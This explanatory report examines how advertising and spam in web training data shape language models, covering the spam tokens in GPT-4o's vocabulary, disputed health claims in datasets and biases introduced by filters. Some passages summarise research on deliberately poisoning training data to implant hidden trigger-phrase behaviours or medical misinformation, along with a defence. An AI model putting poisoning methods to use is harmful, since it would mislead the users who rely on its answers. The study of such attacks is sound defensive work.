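A product can have a high PMI with a subject without being the most likely answer. Suppose each of the 10,000 withdrawal pages mentions a standard treatment three times, while the 4,000 boxes mention the capsule once each. The treatment then has 30,000 mentions and the capsule has 4,000. A model that recommended each in proportion to its mentions would recommend the capsule about 12% of the time, and a model that always gave the most probable answer would never recommend it.

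Removing duplicates can reduce the block's share further, to zero if it deletes every copy. The outcome is worse for subjects with few good pages, where a block may be the only text that recommends anything. Researchers have compared models' output about diseases with how often each disease is mentioned near different groups of people.

A model may also learn less from sources that have proved unreliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people. One random tag marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training text, and another marked statements that contradicted it. When they then trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the first tag.

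The difference was small, and the model still absorbed some of the contradicted statements, which the researchers attribute to the names being close together. The effect appeared only when the famous person's name came last. On the web, a notice about commissions could work like the unreliable tag only if it remains on the page after extraction and other pages contradict the sales claims often enough, but nobody writes rebuttals to most capsules.

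### Changes during and after training

Models depend less on co-occurrence as training goes on. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech to children, in which a word could refer to something in the described surroundings. Early in training, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, relied on how often the word and the thing it referred to appeared together, but their later improvements no longer followed those counts. Chan and colleagues' results show, though, that a frequency bias can shrink without disappearing.

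Text in the prompt can also override an association, but less easily if the association is strong. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The model was more likely to repeat the false answer if the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. A doctor's leaflet in the prompt might therefore override a weak link to the capsule more easily than a link learned from thousands of pages.

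The training that turns a base model into an assistant can change its recommendations. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that pretraining ties certain brands to advice, but that later training on preferred answers moved the models' picks by 11 to 24 percentage points. An assistant's answer is therefore weak evidence of what its base model learned from the web.

### Why deliberate planting is different

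*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of documents to implant a hidden behaviour, however large the training set. That number doesn't apply to product boxes. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other text competes with the planted response, and can write every document to teach the same reaction. The capsule box appears beside a subject that thousands of other pages cover, and rival sites recommend rival products beside the same subject. Its publisher wants clicks and has no reason to make the text easy for a model to learn or hard for a filter to find.

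## Chinese gambling and pornography spam in the vocabulary of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, hundreds of the tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. A vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. OpenAI keeps its training data secret but publishes this list, so outsiders could search the list for spam. This is the best-documented case of commercial clutter affecting a widely used model.

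### Byte-pair encoding

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. The software's first tokens are single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

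Suppose a sample contains the word "slot" 50 times, "slow" 20 times and "lot" 10 times. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 80 | lo |
| 2 | s + lo | 70 | slo |
| 3 | slo + t | 50 | slot |

"Slot" is now a single token, while "slow" still takes two. The fragment "slo" stays in the vocabulary, although it is now used only for "slow". Each new token gets the next free number as its ID, so a low ID usually means a frequent string.

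*tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the guide to OpenAI's tokenizer software, gives the English example "encoding", which often becomes two tokens, "encod" and "ing". The software usually splits the sample at spaces before merging, so an English token rarely covers more than one word. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a whole advertising slogan can become one token if enough pages repeat it.

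Vocabularies have also grown. GPT-2's had 50,257 tokens, according to *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). GPT-4's has about 100,000, fewer than 900 of which contain Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. OpenAI doubled the size for GPT-4o, partly to handle languages other than English more efficiently. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Hindi text that went from 90 tokens to 31. The larger vocabulary also had much more room for long Chinese phrases of any kind.

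### The discovery in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, listed the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary and found that most came from spam and pornography sites. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to May 14.

MIT Technology Review soon covered the story in *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). Of the 100 longest Chinese tokens, only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest were gambling or pornography terms. The longest, at about ten characters, means "free Japanese porn video to watch". The magazine also reported that typing these tokens could make GPT-4o give completely unrelated answers and, in rare cases, answers that OpenAI's rules forbid.

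A list of the longest tokens exaggerates the amount of spam in the vocabulary, because slogans are longer than ordinary Chinese words. Measuring the extent of the spam required labeling the shorter tokens as well.

### What the 773 polluted tokens are

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. Twelve native speakers labelled a token as polluted if its content was undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six of the labellers had doctorates in subjects such as Chinese linguistics and sociology, and the other six were undergraduates.

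Some spam phrases look innocent, so the labellers searched Google when they were unsure. They chose a gambling or adult label if at least three of the first five results were of that kind. "Green grass", for example, is the name of a well-known pornography app.

| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Example in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% | "everyday lottery" |
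| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% | "green grass" |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% | "watch online" |
| Odd phrases | 34 | 2.1% | "leave something for the master" |
| Unofficial game servers | 14 | 0.8% | "Legend private server" |
| All polluted tokens | 773 | 46.6% | |

Other labellers might have accepted ordinary phrases like "watch online", but gambling and adult tokens alone make up 41% of the long Chinese tokens. The paper's abstract gives a lower share for these two groups, "more than 23%", which doesn't match the paper's own counts. That figure probably comes from a larger set of 3,920 labelled tokens, which seems to include two-character tokens. The 773 tokens make up only about 0.4% of the whole vocabulary.

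To check other vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to apply the same labels with the help of Google results. It flagged 118 long Chinese tokens in BLOOM (1.7%), 48 in Alibaba's Qwen models (1.0%) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3 (0.2%). Some of these look like false alarms, such as the names of the video platform iQiYi and the game League of Legends.

The researchers found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that the text used to build it may have been clean. But the vocabulary has so few Chinese tokens that it had little room for spam slogans, so their absence is weak evidence that the text was clean.

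### Explaining and repeating the tokens

To test whether OpenAI's models handle polluted tokens normally, Zhang and colleagues asked them to explain each token and, separately, to repeat it. They used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the explanations and counted a repetition as correct only if every character matched. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Explained, normal tokens | Explained, polluted tokens | Repeated, normal tokens | Repeated, polluted tokens |
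|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo serves as a control because it uses GPT-4's vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into shorter tokens that also occur in ordinary text. It repeated every polluted phrase correctly, while GPT-4o failed on nearly half of them. Copying a phrase doesn't require knowing what it means, so the obscurity of the phrases can't explain the failures. Refusing to repeat a pornographic phrase would also count as a failure, but GPT-4-turbo never refused.

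Obscurity explains part of the gap between polluted and normal tokens in the explanation test. GPT-4-turbo scored 13.9 percentage points lower on polluted tokens than on normal ones, while GPT-4o scored 44.3 points lower. If both models had similar knowledge of gambling sites, roughly 30 of those 44 points would be due to how GPT-4o handles the tokens.

### A news page with gambling text at both ends

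One explanation is that the model saw these tokens in training, but almost only alongside other spam. To illustrate this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o's vocabulary to split a Chinese news page from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, into tokens. Most of the page, stored in October 2019, is a normal article, but gambling text fills the beginning and the end, and one token, the name of an online lottery game, occurs 67 times.

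How the text got there is unknown, though spammers often hijack parts of reputable sites. The sales text here is a string of keywords, unlike the capsule pitch on the invented health page.

A model that trains on such a page learns that the most likely text after one gambling phrase is another gambling phrase. The examples in its later training as an assistant probably contain hardly any of these phrases, so it doesn't learn to explain or repeat them. When a user types one, the model may continue with related spam, as it learned to do in pretraining.

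PMI, the measure of association from the previous section, shows why spam terms would become linked more strongly to one another than to the news. Suppose 1% of pages carry the same gambling block, whatever the article's subject, and two phrases occur only in that block. Their PMI with each other is log₂(0.01/(0.01 × 0.01)), or about 6.6 bits, while the PMI of either phrase with any news subject is zero. A model trained on such pages could therefore learn that one lottery name follows another without learning to mention lotteries in an answer about the news.

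Zhang and colleagues describe their explanation as an assumption, and a single page can't confirm it. They show examples of wrong answers but don't count how many contained other spam phrases, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Estimating the spam in mC4

The researchers also tried to estimate the amount of spam in the training text from a vocabulary. They used Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word should occur about ten times as often as the thousandth. Byte-pair encoding creates the most frequent tokens first, so a token's ID can stand in for its rank.

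They built vocabularies from four public datasets with some Chinese web pages mixed in, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted curves of the form

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ,

where i is the token's ID, F(i) is its estimated frequency, and a and b are the fitted numbers. One curve runs through the middle of the data and two others mark its upper and lower edges. The share of polluted text is then

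R = Σ F(i) · S(i) over the polluted tokens / Σ F(i) · S(i) over all Chinese tokens,

where S(i) is the token's length in bytes.

This works on an unknown dataset only if a curve fitted to one dataset also fits another. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the polluted tokens fell between the edges fitted on a different dataset, but for the dataset Dolma only 60 to 69% did. The edges are also deliberately wide, so a token can fall between them even if the middle curve gives a poor estimate of its frequency.

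mC4 is public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare their estimate with the real data. The curve put the polluted share of its Chinese text at 3.13%. The true figure, after they had checked each token by hand in mC4, was 2.14%. The estimate was therefore almost half as large again as the true value, and the breakdown by category was less accurate still.

The formula for these percentages includes only the text of the polluted tokens. It excludes the ordinary words in the same advertisements and any advertising that doesn't involve gambling, pornography or the other labelled categories. Commercial clutter as a whole must therefore make up more than 2.14% of mC4's Chinese text.

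### One performer's name and GPT-4o's training data

GPT-4o has no public dataset to check against. Zhang and colleagues chose the name of a Japanese adult film performer, which is a single token (ID 185,946). Three fragments of the name are also tokens, left over from earlier merges as "slo" was in the example above. The researchers determined that these fragments occur only as part of this name.

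They used their curve to estimate from the name's token ID that it makes up 0.000085% of GPT-4o's training text. They then measured the name's share of the text on Common Crawl pages that contain it. Dividing the first share by the second gave an estimate that such pages make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. These figures imply that the name is only about 0.017% of the text on these pages, so nearly all of the 0.5% is other text.

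As a check, the researchers mixed pages containing the name into the Pile, a public and mostly English dataset, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name received the ID 181,497, close to its ID in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the IDs of its fragments were also close to the real ones. Higher or lower rates gave clearly different IDs. The result shows that the calculation is consistent, but the Pile was also one of the four datasets used to produce the curve. GPT-4o's vocabulary comes from a different mixture of languages, which could shift the ID even at the same rate of spam.

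It is also unclear whether the 0.5% is a share of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, which the paper's introduction refers to, or of all its training data, which the abstract refers to. The test with the Pile mixed the pages into the whole dataset. If Chinese made up 5% of the data, 0.5% of the Chinese part would be 0.025% of the total.

The claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" seems to result from the formula's weighting by length. The greeting's ID is 188,633, almost the same as the name's, so the curve gives the two nearly equal frequencies. But the name has five characters and the greeting has two, a ratio of 2.5. The estimate therefore implies that the name takes up about 2.6 times as much text, not that it occurs 2.6 times as often. Even equal frequency would be odd for a performer's name and an everyday greeting.

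### From the vocabulary to the training data

All of this assumes that the text used to build the vocabulary resembles the text the model trained on. But *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes GPT-4o's trouble with Chinese to a vocabulary that OpenAI built independently of the training data. OpenAI hasn't published the text it used for the vocabulary or for training.

Other developers' practices show that the data used to build a vocabulary can differ from the data used to train the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek built its vocabulary from 24 GB of text, a tiny part of what a large model trains on. Alibaba started with GPT-4's vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, so Qwen's small number of polluted tokens doesn't prove that its training data was clean. A developer might also build the vocabulary from a raw crawl and filter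 the crawl before training, which would leave spam in the vocabulary that the model was never trained on.

A model can produce odd output for such tokens without having learned anything from spam. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* explains that a model stores a row of adjustable numbers for each token and looks up that row whenever the token appears. If a token never occurs in training, its row carries no useful information about the characters it stands for. The model therefore cannot explain the token, and its training never required it to produce the token. Researchers call tokens with little or no training under-trained.

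The best-known example comes from GPT-2, whose vocabulary includes the username "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, an online discussion, points out that "GoldMagikarp" is also a token, although it would rarely occur outside the full name. The fragments of the performer's name probably have the same problem, because once the whole name is one token, almost no training text is split into those fragments.

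Cleaning the training data can therefore make this problem worse if the developer keeps the old vocabulary. Filtering out spam pages removes some of the few examples from which the model could learn what the spam tokens mean. Removing duplicates has the same effect on phrases that entered the vocabulary because one template was copied thousands of times.

GPT-4o's test results suggest that many of the tokens appeared in its training data. It explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens and repeated 54.2%, which would be very unlikely if none of them had appeared there. It is harder to tell how often they appeared, and whether they were on spam pages or elsewhere.

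Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined this question in gpt-oss, which has publicly released parameters and nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. About 936 tokens had rows of very small numbers, probably because they never occurred in training. These were mostly reserved tokens and bytes that don't appear in valid text. Many Chinese gambling and pornography tokens had rows of unusually large numbers, so training had apparently changed them. A commenter objected that the size of a row depends on several things and isn't conclusive evidence.

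Finke then asked GPT-5, gpt-oss and related models to translate the Chinese tokens with the largest rows, four times each. GPT-5 got 18 of the 49 tokens in the results right every time and 19 wrong every time. Anthropic's Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, always answered correctly. Finke concludes that OpenAI's models trained on some phrases from adult sites, but probably not on the ones they failed to recognise.

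The models could have learned that a phrase is pornographic from a list that moderators use to block spam, without seeing the spam itself. The phrases they recognised tended to have more search results (a correlation of 0.45) on GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosts such lists as well as some spam. Another limitation is that the evidence concerns GPT-5 and gpt-oss, whose training data may differ from GPT-4o's.

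The tokens are therefore good evidence that the text used to build the vocabulary contained a lot of repeated Chinese spam. The evidence that some of this spam reached the training data is weaker, and the 0.5% estimate is too uncertain to show how much did. The failures occurred when researchers typed the spam phrases themselves, and none of the tests examined whether GPT-4o mentions gambling or pornography when asked about an ordinary subject.

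### Whether models of 2026 still use the vocabulary

OpenAI has kept this vocabulary, called o200k, for many later models. Zhang and colleagues list o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 among them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card describes an extended version with 201,088 tokens. The documentation of *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a third-party tokenizer library, lists o200k for the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.4. According to Jain, OpenAI's own software still used o200k as its example in August 2026, but that doesn't show which vocabulary the newest models use.

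GPT-5.5 could have a different vocabulary. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks OpenAI's releases, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as calling GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train" in April 2026. Developers can change the vocabulary most easily when they pre-train a new model, because it has to learn the vectors for every token from scratch anyway. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* says that the same text can produce different token counts in different models, but it doesn't name any model's vocabulary.

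The published tests date from 2025, so it is also uncertain whether the newest models still fail. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 did about as badly as GPT-4o, and GPT-5 still failed on many tokens. A model with the same vocabulary could do better if its developers trained it to explain and repeat the polluted tokens.

Developers with access to OpenAI's models can test for the old vocabulary without seeing the training data. OpenAI reports the number of input tokens for each request, so developers can send the same request with and without the ten-character pornography phrase and compare the counts. If the phrase adds only one token, it is still in the vocabulary.

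## What has been measured on health, drugs and other sensitive subjects

There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether commercial clutter skews a model's answers on health, drugs, gambling, debt or self-harm. Researchers would need to train two models on the same web pages, one with the affiliate and recommendation blocks left in and one with them removed, and then ask both about, say, sleep during opioid withdrawal.

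The other evidence is indirect or rests on an analogy. Indirect evidence covers one step between the web page and the model's answer, such as how many pages support a false health claim, or whether a model's associations follow the counts in its training text. Evidence by analogy comes from text that differs from clutter in an important way, such as falsehoods that researchers planted. Most of this evidence concerns health, and very little concerns gambling, debt or self-harm.

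### Opioid prescribing by models trained on different text

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It introduces HC4, a training set of 89 billion tokens of healthcare text, and compares models trained on it with models trained on the general datasets SlimPajama and FineWeb. The researchers tested whether the models' tendency to prescribe opioids changed with details such as the patient's ethnicity or age.

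Models trained on HC4, a collection of healthcare text, overprescribed for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Middle Eastern or North African, and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed other patterns, so healthcare text can introduce biases of its own.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of clutter, because HC4 and FineWeb differ in subject matter, style and vocabulary as well as in advertising. The patterns also varied between model designs (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral), so the training text was not the only cause.

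### Pages that support disputed health claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims in the public training sets Dolma, C4 and RedPajama. For each claim, they searched for pages containing two keywords, such as "chelation" and "cancer", and took up to 100 pages on which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other. They then used GPT-4o to classify each page as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.

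The distance limit was set because the two keywords often appeared on the same page without being related. It also means that the counts mostly miss product boxes several paragraphs away from the relevant term, and instead measure what pages claim in their own sentences.

The support ratio is the number of supporting pages divided by the total number of supporting and opposing pages. The table shows eight of the 12 claims. Gerson therapy is an alternative cancer treatment based on diet, and chelation is a treatment for metal poisoning.

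| Claim | Support ratio, Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Estimated supporting pages in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
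| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | no pages | 35% | 27,000 |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

Many pages fell into neither group. The researchers read some of them and found mostly low-quality text, such as long lists of terms, and many near-duplicates. That description fits templated spam, although the researchers don't use the term.

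GPT-4o also classified the supporting pages in Dolma by source. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. This is the best available evidence that commercial sites bring doubtful health claims into training data.

This evidence about clutter is still only indirect. The label "commercial health" describes a whole site, and the researchers' example is a site selling a blood pressure monitor, whose pages may be accurate. GPT-4o was also given only the address and first 5,000 characters of each page, so a product box further down couldn't affect the label.

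### Whether the models repeated the claims

Jia and colleagues then asked four general models (Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct) about the claims. When the question was whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question was worded as if the claim were true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 54% of answers denied it and 31% supported it. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, with 17% of answers supporting the claims for the first kind of question and 27% for the second.

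The link between these answers and the training data is weak. The researchers scored each model's answers from 0 for a denial to 2 for support. The scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting pages. With only 12 claims, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

Some details suggest that the support ratio matters more than the number of pages. Magnet therapy and fluoride had the highest support ratios, and none of the three models with public training data denied either claim. Yet magnet therapy had only about 330 supporting pages in Dolma, compared with 46,000 for vaccines and autism. When the researchers split the claims into halves by support ratio, Alpaca's average score was 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half. When they split the claims by number of pages instead, its average was 1.33 in the lower half and 0.67 in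 the upper half.

This fits the formula from Mohri and colleagues, in which a model's answer depends on the share of similar passages that are wrong. If the formula holds for product claims, the capsule would be a bigger problem than you would expect from its page count, because few pages contradict it. Another possible explanation is that training after pretraining may have taught the models to deny a link between vaccines and autism, since the controversy is famous. Jia and colleagues note that OLMo and Flan T5 had no specifically medical data at that stage, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

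Page counts predicted the models' accuracy much better for medical vocabulary. The researchers tested the models on 147 abbreviations from hospital notes, each paired with its meaning. Accuracy rose with the number of training pages on which the abbreviation really had that meaning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. The number of pages that merely contained both terms predicted accuracy less well (0.44 to 0.66). This may be because a model learns less from two terms that share a page by accident, as the nurse's article and the capsule do. But many abbreviations are ambiguous ("CA" can mean cancer or California), which would also make the simpler count less accurate.

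### Diseases and groups of people

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a training set mentions a disease near words for a group of people, how strongly models connect the two, and how common the disease really is in that group.

The study counted how often 89 diseases appeared in the Pile within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. It also recorded the scores that Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile, gave to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", built from ten templates. For 15 of the diseases, it also had official US figures.

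The counts predicted some parts of the models' rankings of racial and ethnic groups but not others:

| Position in the ranking | Counts in the Pile | Pythia and Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| First | white, for 87 of 89 diseases | white or Black, for most diseases |
| Second to last | Indigenous, for 86 diseases | Hispanic, for almost all diseases |
| Last | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander |

The models and the counts generally agreed poorly on which group came first for a disease. Agreement was better for gender, where men came first for 59 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, but larger models followed the counts less closely than smaller ones. Agreement was no better for diseases that the Pile mentions often. These results are weaker than suggested in the paper's introduction, which describes the models' scores as in line with the data regardless of model size.

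Errors in the counts could explain part of the mismatch. Chen and colleagues found it impractical to run software that distinguishes different uses of a word, so "white blood cells" counted as a mention of white people. This probably helped white people rank first in mentions for nearly every disease. Such errors make a real link between data and model harder to detect, so the poor agreement doesn't prove that the counts have no influence.

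The match with real prevalence was worse. The researchers measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five groups make ten pairs, so a model that put seven pairs in the right order would score 0.4. Pythia and Mamba scored close to zero. The researchers also tested other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, in four languages. The best score was 0.33, and the median was −0.05, which is about what random guessing would give. Indigenous people often had the highest real rates of disease, but the Pile rarely mentions them.

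Training after pretraining didn't correct this. With Llama 2 70B, some methods hardly changed the ranking of racial groups. All of them made the model favour women over men more often in English, and favour Black people less often.

*Cross-Care* is indirect evidence because it doesn't separate commercial text from the rest. It does show that a model's medical associations can be badly wrong for reasons that needn't involve advertising. It also gives reason not to predict a model's recommendations just by counting how many pages about opioid withdrawal carry a box advertising capsules.

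### Sentiment about ethnic groups

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found a better match between data and model in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, though only for two groups. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one trained on C4, with 294,000 questions. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, who was a bad driver. Of the 15 ethnicities, the model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab".

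In C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the words with a positive or negative tone were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, so the size of the gap depends on which sites a dataset includes.

The researchers note that they haven't shown that the text caused the model's bias. They also didn't look at commercial pages separately. Such pages could affect these counts, since Hugging Face found words about dating near the names of religions in FineWeb.

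### False medical text planted on purpose

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues added false medical articles to training data and trained models on it. Their main result, as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The 2,000 machine-written articles this required cost five dollars to produce.

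*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. Those general scores did not show that the models' answers on one medical subject had become worse.

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, attributes the weakness to the models' dependence on unverified text from the internet. The capsule pitch is also unverified internet text, and the two cases are alike in one other respect. The false vaccine articles had to compete with many honest pages about vaccines, as the capsule pitch has to compete with pages about standard treatments. This makes the result a closer analogy for advertising than attacks that use a trigger phrase.

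But the planted text differed from clutter in at least three ways. It was false and written to mislead, while the product box's claim that the capsule is "easy to take" may well be true. It also consisted of whole articles about the subject, not a 60-word box that never mentions opioid withdrawal. Finally, the researchers put it straight into the training data, but a product box first has to get past an extractor, duplicate removal and a quality filter.

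It is also unclear how the amounts compare. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 150 million tokens. If the capsule pitch is about 80 tokens long, nearly 1.9 million copies would have to survive to reach that share. A few thousand might be enough if the number of documents matters more than the share, as Souly and colleagues found for trigger phrases. Jia and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility, that the pitch's share of pages on the same subject matters most.

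Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. According to the review, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a check might flag a claim that the capsule treats opioid withdrawal, but it would probably miss an answer that just recommends the capsule as gentle and easy to take.

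### How commercial pages on health and addiction are

Jia and colleagues' work on abbreviations gives a rough idea of how much medical text is commercial. They classified up to 100 relevant Dolma pages for each abbreviation in two test sets. For the median abbreviation, commercial health sites supplied 9% of the pages in one set and 6% in the other, while research papers supplied 46% and 33%.

The commercial share varied widely from term to term. Commercial sites supplied 54% of the pages on which "ES" meant "extra strength", a phrase from product labels, and 48% of those on which "inh" meant "inhalation". The median probably understates the commercial share of pages that patients read, because hospital abbreviations appear mostly in professional writing.

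The WebOrganizer labels from Wettig and colleagues offer another approach. The researchers computed the normalised pointwise mutual information between every topic and every format. This is PMI rescaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always occur together:

NPMI = log[p(t, f) / (p(t) · p(f))] / log[1 / p(t, f)],

where t is the topic and f is the format. Most values were close to zero.

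Two topics can both look nearly independent of format on the NPMI scale even though one has more than twice the share of product pages as the other. If the NPMI between health and product pages were exactly 0, product pages would make up 11.5% of health text, the same as in the whole set. At 0.1 they would make up about 18%, and at −0.1 about 7%.

The evidence on addiction consists of documented cases. The Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Ethical questions arise over links between rehab operators and online sites* summarises Cat Ferguson's reporting for The Verge. Ferguson found that some popular publications about addiction and treatment are also marketing arms for treatment centres. People in the industry know about these connections, but readers looking for impartial information are less likely to know.

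The Research Society on Alcoholism (2025) describes a study by Alex Russell and colleagues of Twitter posts about recovery. People mostly used the site to give and get support or argue for better policies, but the treatment industry posted enough content to pose a risk to people seeking guidance. The society adds that earlier research found predatory marketing and fraud in how the industry presents itself online.

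Neither source estimates what share of web pages about addiction is commercial, but they point to a kind of sales text that the cleaning methods in earlier sections would mostly miss. A well-written article that a treatment centre paid for has no product box to remove, no repeated template and no spammy wording for a classifier to detect. Much of this text falls outside the definition of clutter used here because people wrote it individually, but a model still learns from it.

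### What C4's word list removed

Filters can skew a dataset too. C4 excludes pages containing any word on a list of obscenities, which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions and includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this rule to see what it had removed.

The rule cut the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

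The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

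The rule also affected dialects very differently. A language model trained on tweets estimated which variety of English each page was written in:

| Variety of English | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The classifier put 97.8% of the pages left in C4 after filtering in the white-aligned group and 0.07% in the African American group. It was trained on tweets and may make mistakes on web pages, but the differences in removal rates are very large.

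Later developers have used narrower methods. For example, Penedo and colleagues use a check on web addresses, which does not remove an article about sexual health on an ordinary medical site.

### Whether filtering leaves a larger commercial share

If a filter removes frank, informative pages about a subject and leaves the sales pages, the subject becomes more commercial even though the filter adds nothing. Let s be the commercial share before filtering, c the fraction of commercial pages that the filter removes, and i the fraction of other pages that it removes. The share afterwards is

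s′ = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − i)].

The share rises if i is greater than c. There appears to be no published measurement of these two rates for any sensitive subject.

The length of the pages that C4's rule removed suggests that the rule could increase the commercial share of pages on some subjects, because a long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word. If each word on some health subject had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being forbidden, a 200-word sales page would have a 4% chance of removal and a 2,000-word guide a 33% chance. If 300 of 1,000 pages on the subject were sales pages of that length and the rest were guides, the rule would raise the commercial share from 30% to 38%.

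On sex toys and pornography, the rule may instead remove more commercial pages than informative ones, because shops that sell them use the listed words all the time. It may make little difference on opioid withdrawal, since writing about it requires fewer of those words.

Quality filters seem to work against shops. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They grouped the sites by subject, took one other page from each site, and ran ten common filters on those pages. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of the pages from individuals' sites and 28.3% of those from organisations. The rates for particular groups, which the researchers labelled with typical words, varied much more:

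| Typical words of the group | Pages removed by Gopher's rules |
|---|---|
| "law, legal" | 19% |
| "insurance, care" | 20% |
| "financial, clients" | 20% |
| "products, quality" | 37% |
| "online, store" | 40% |
| "fashion, women" | 47% |

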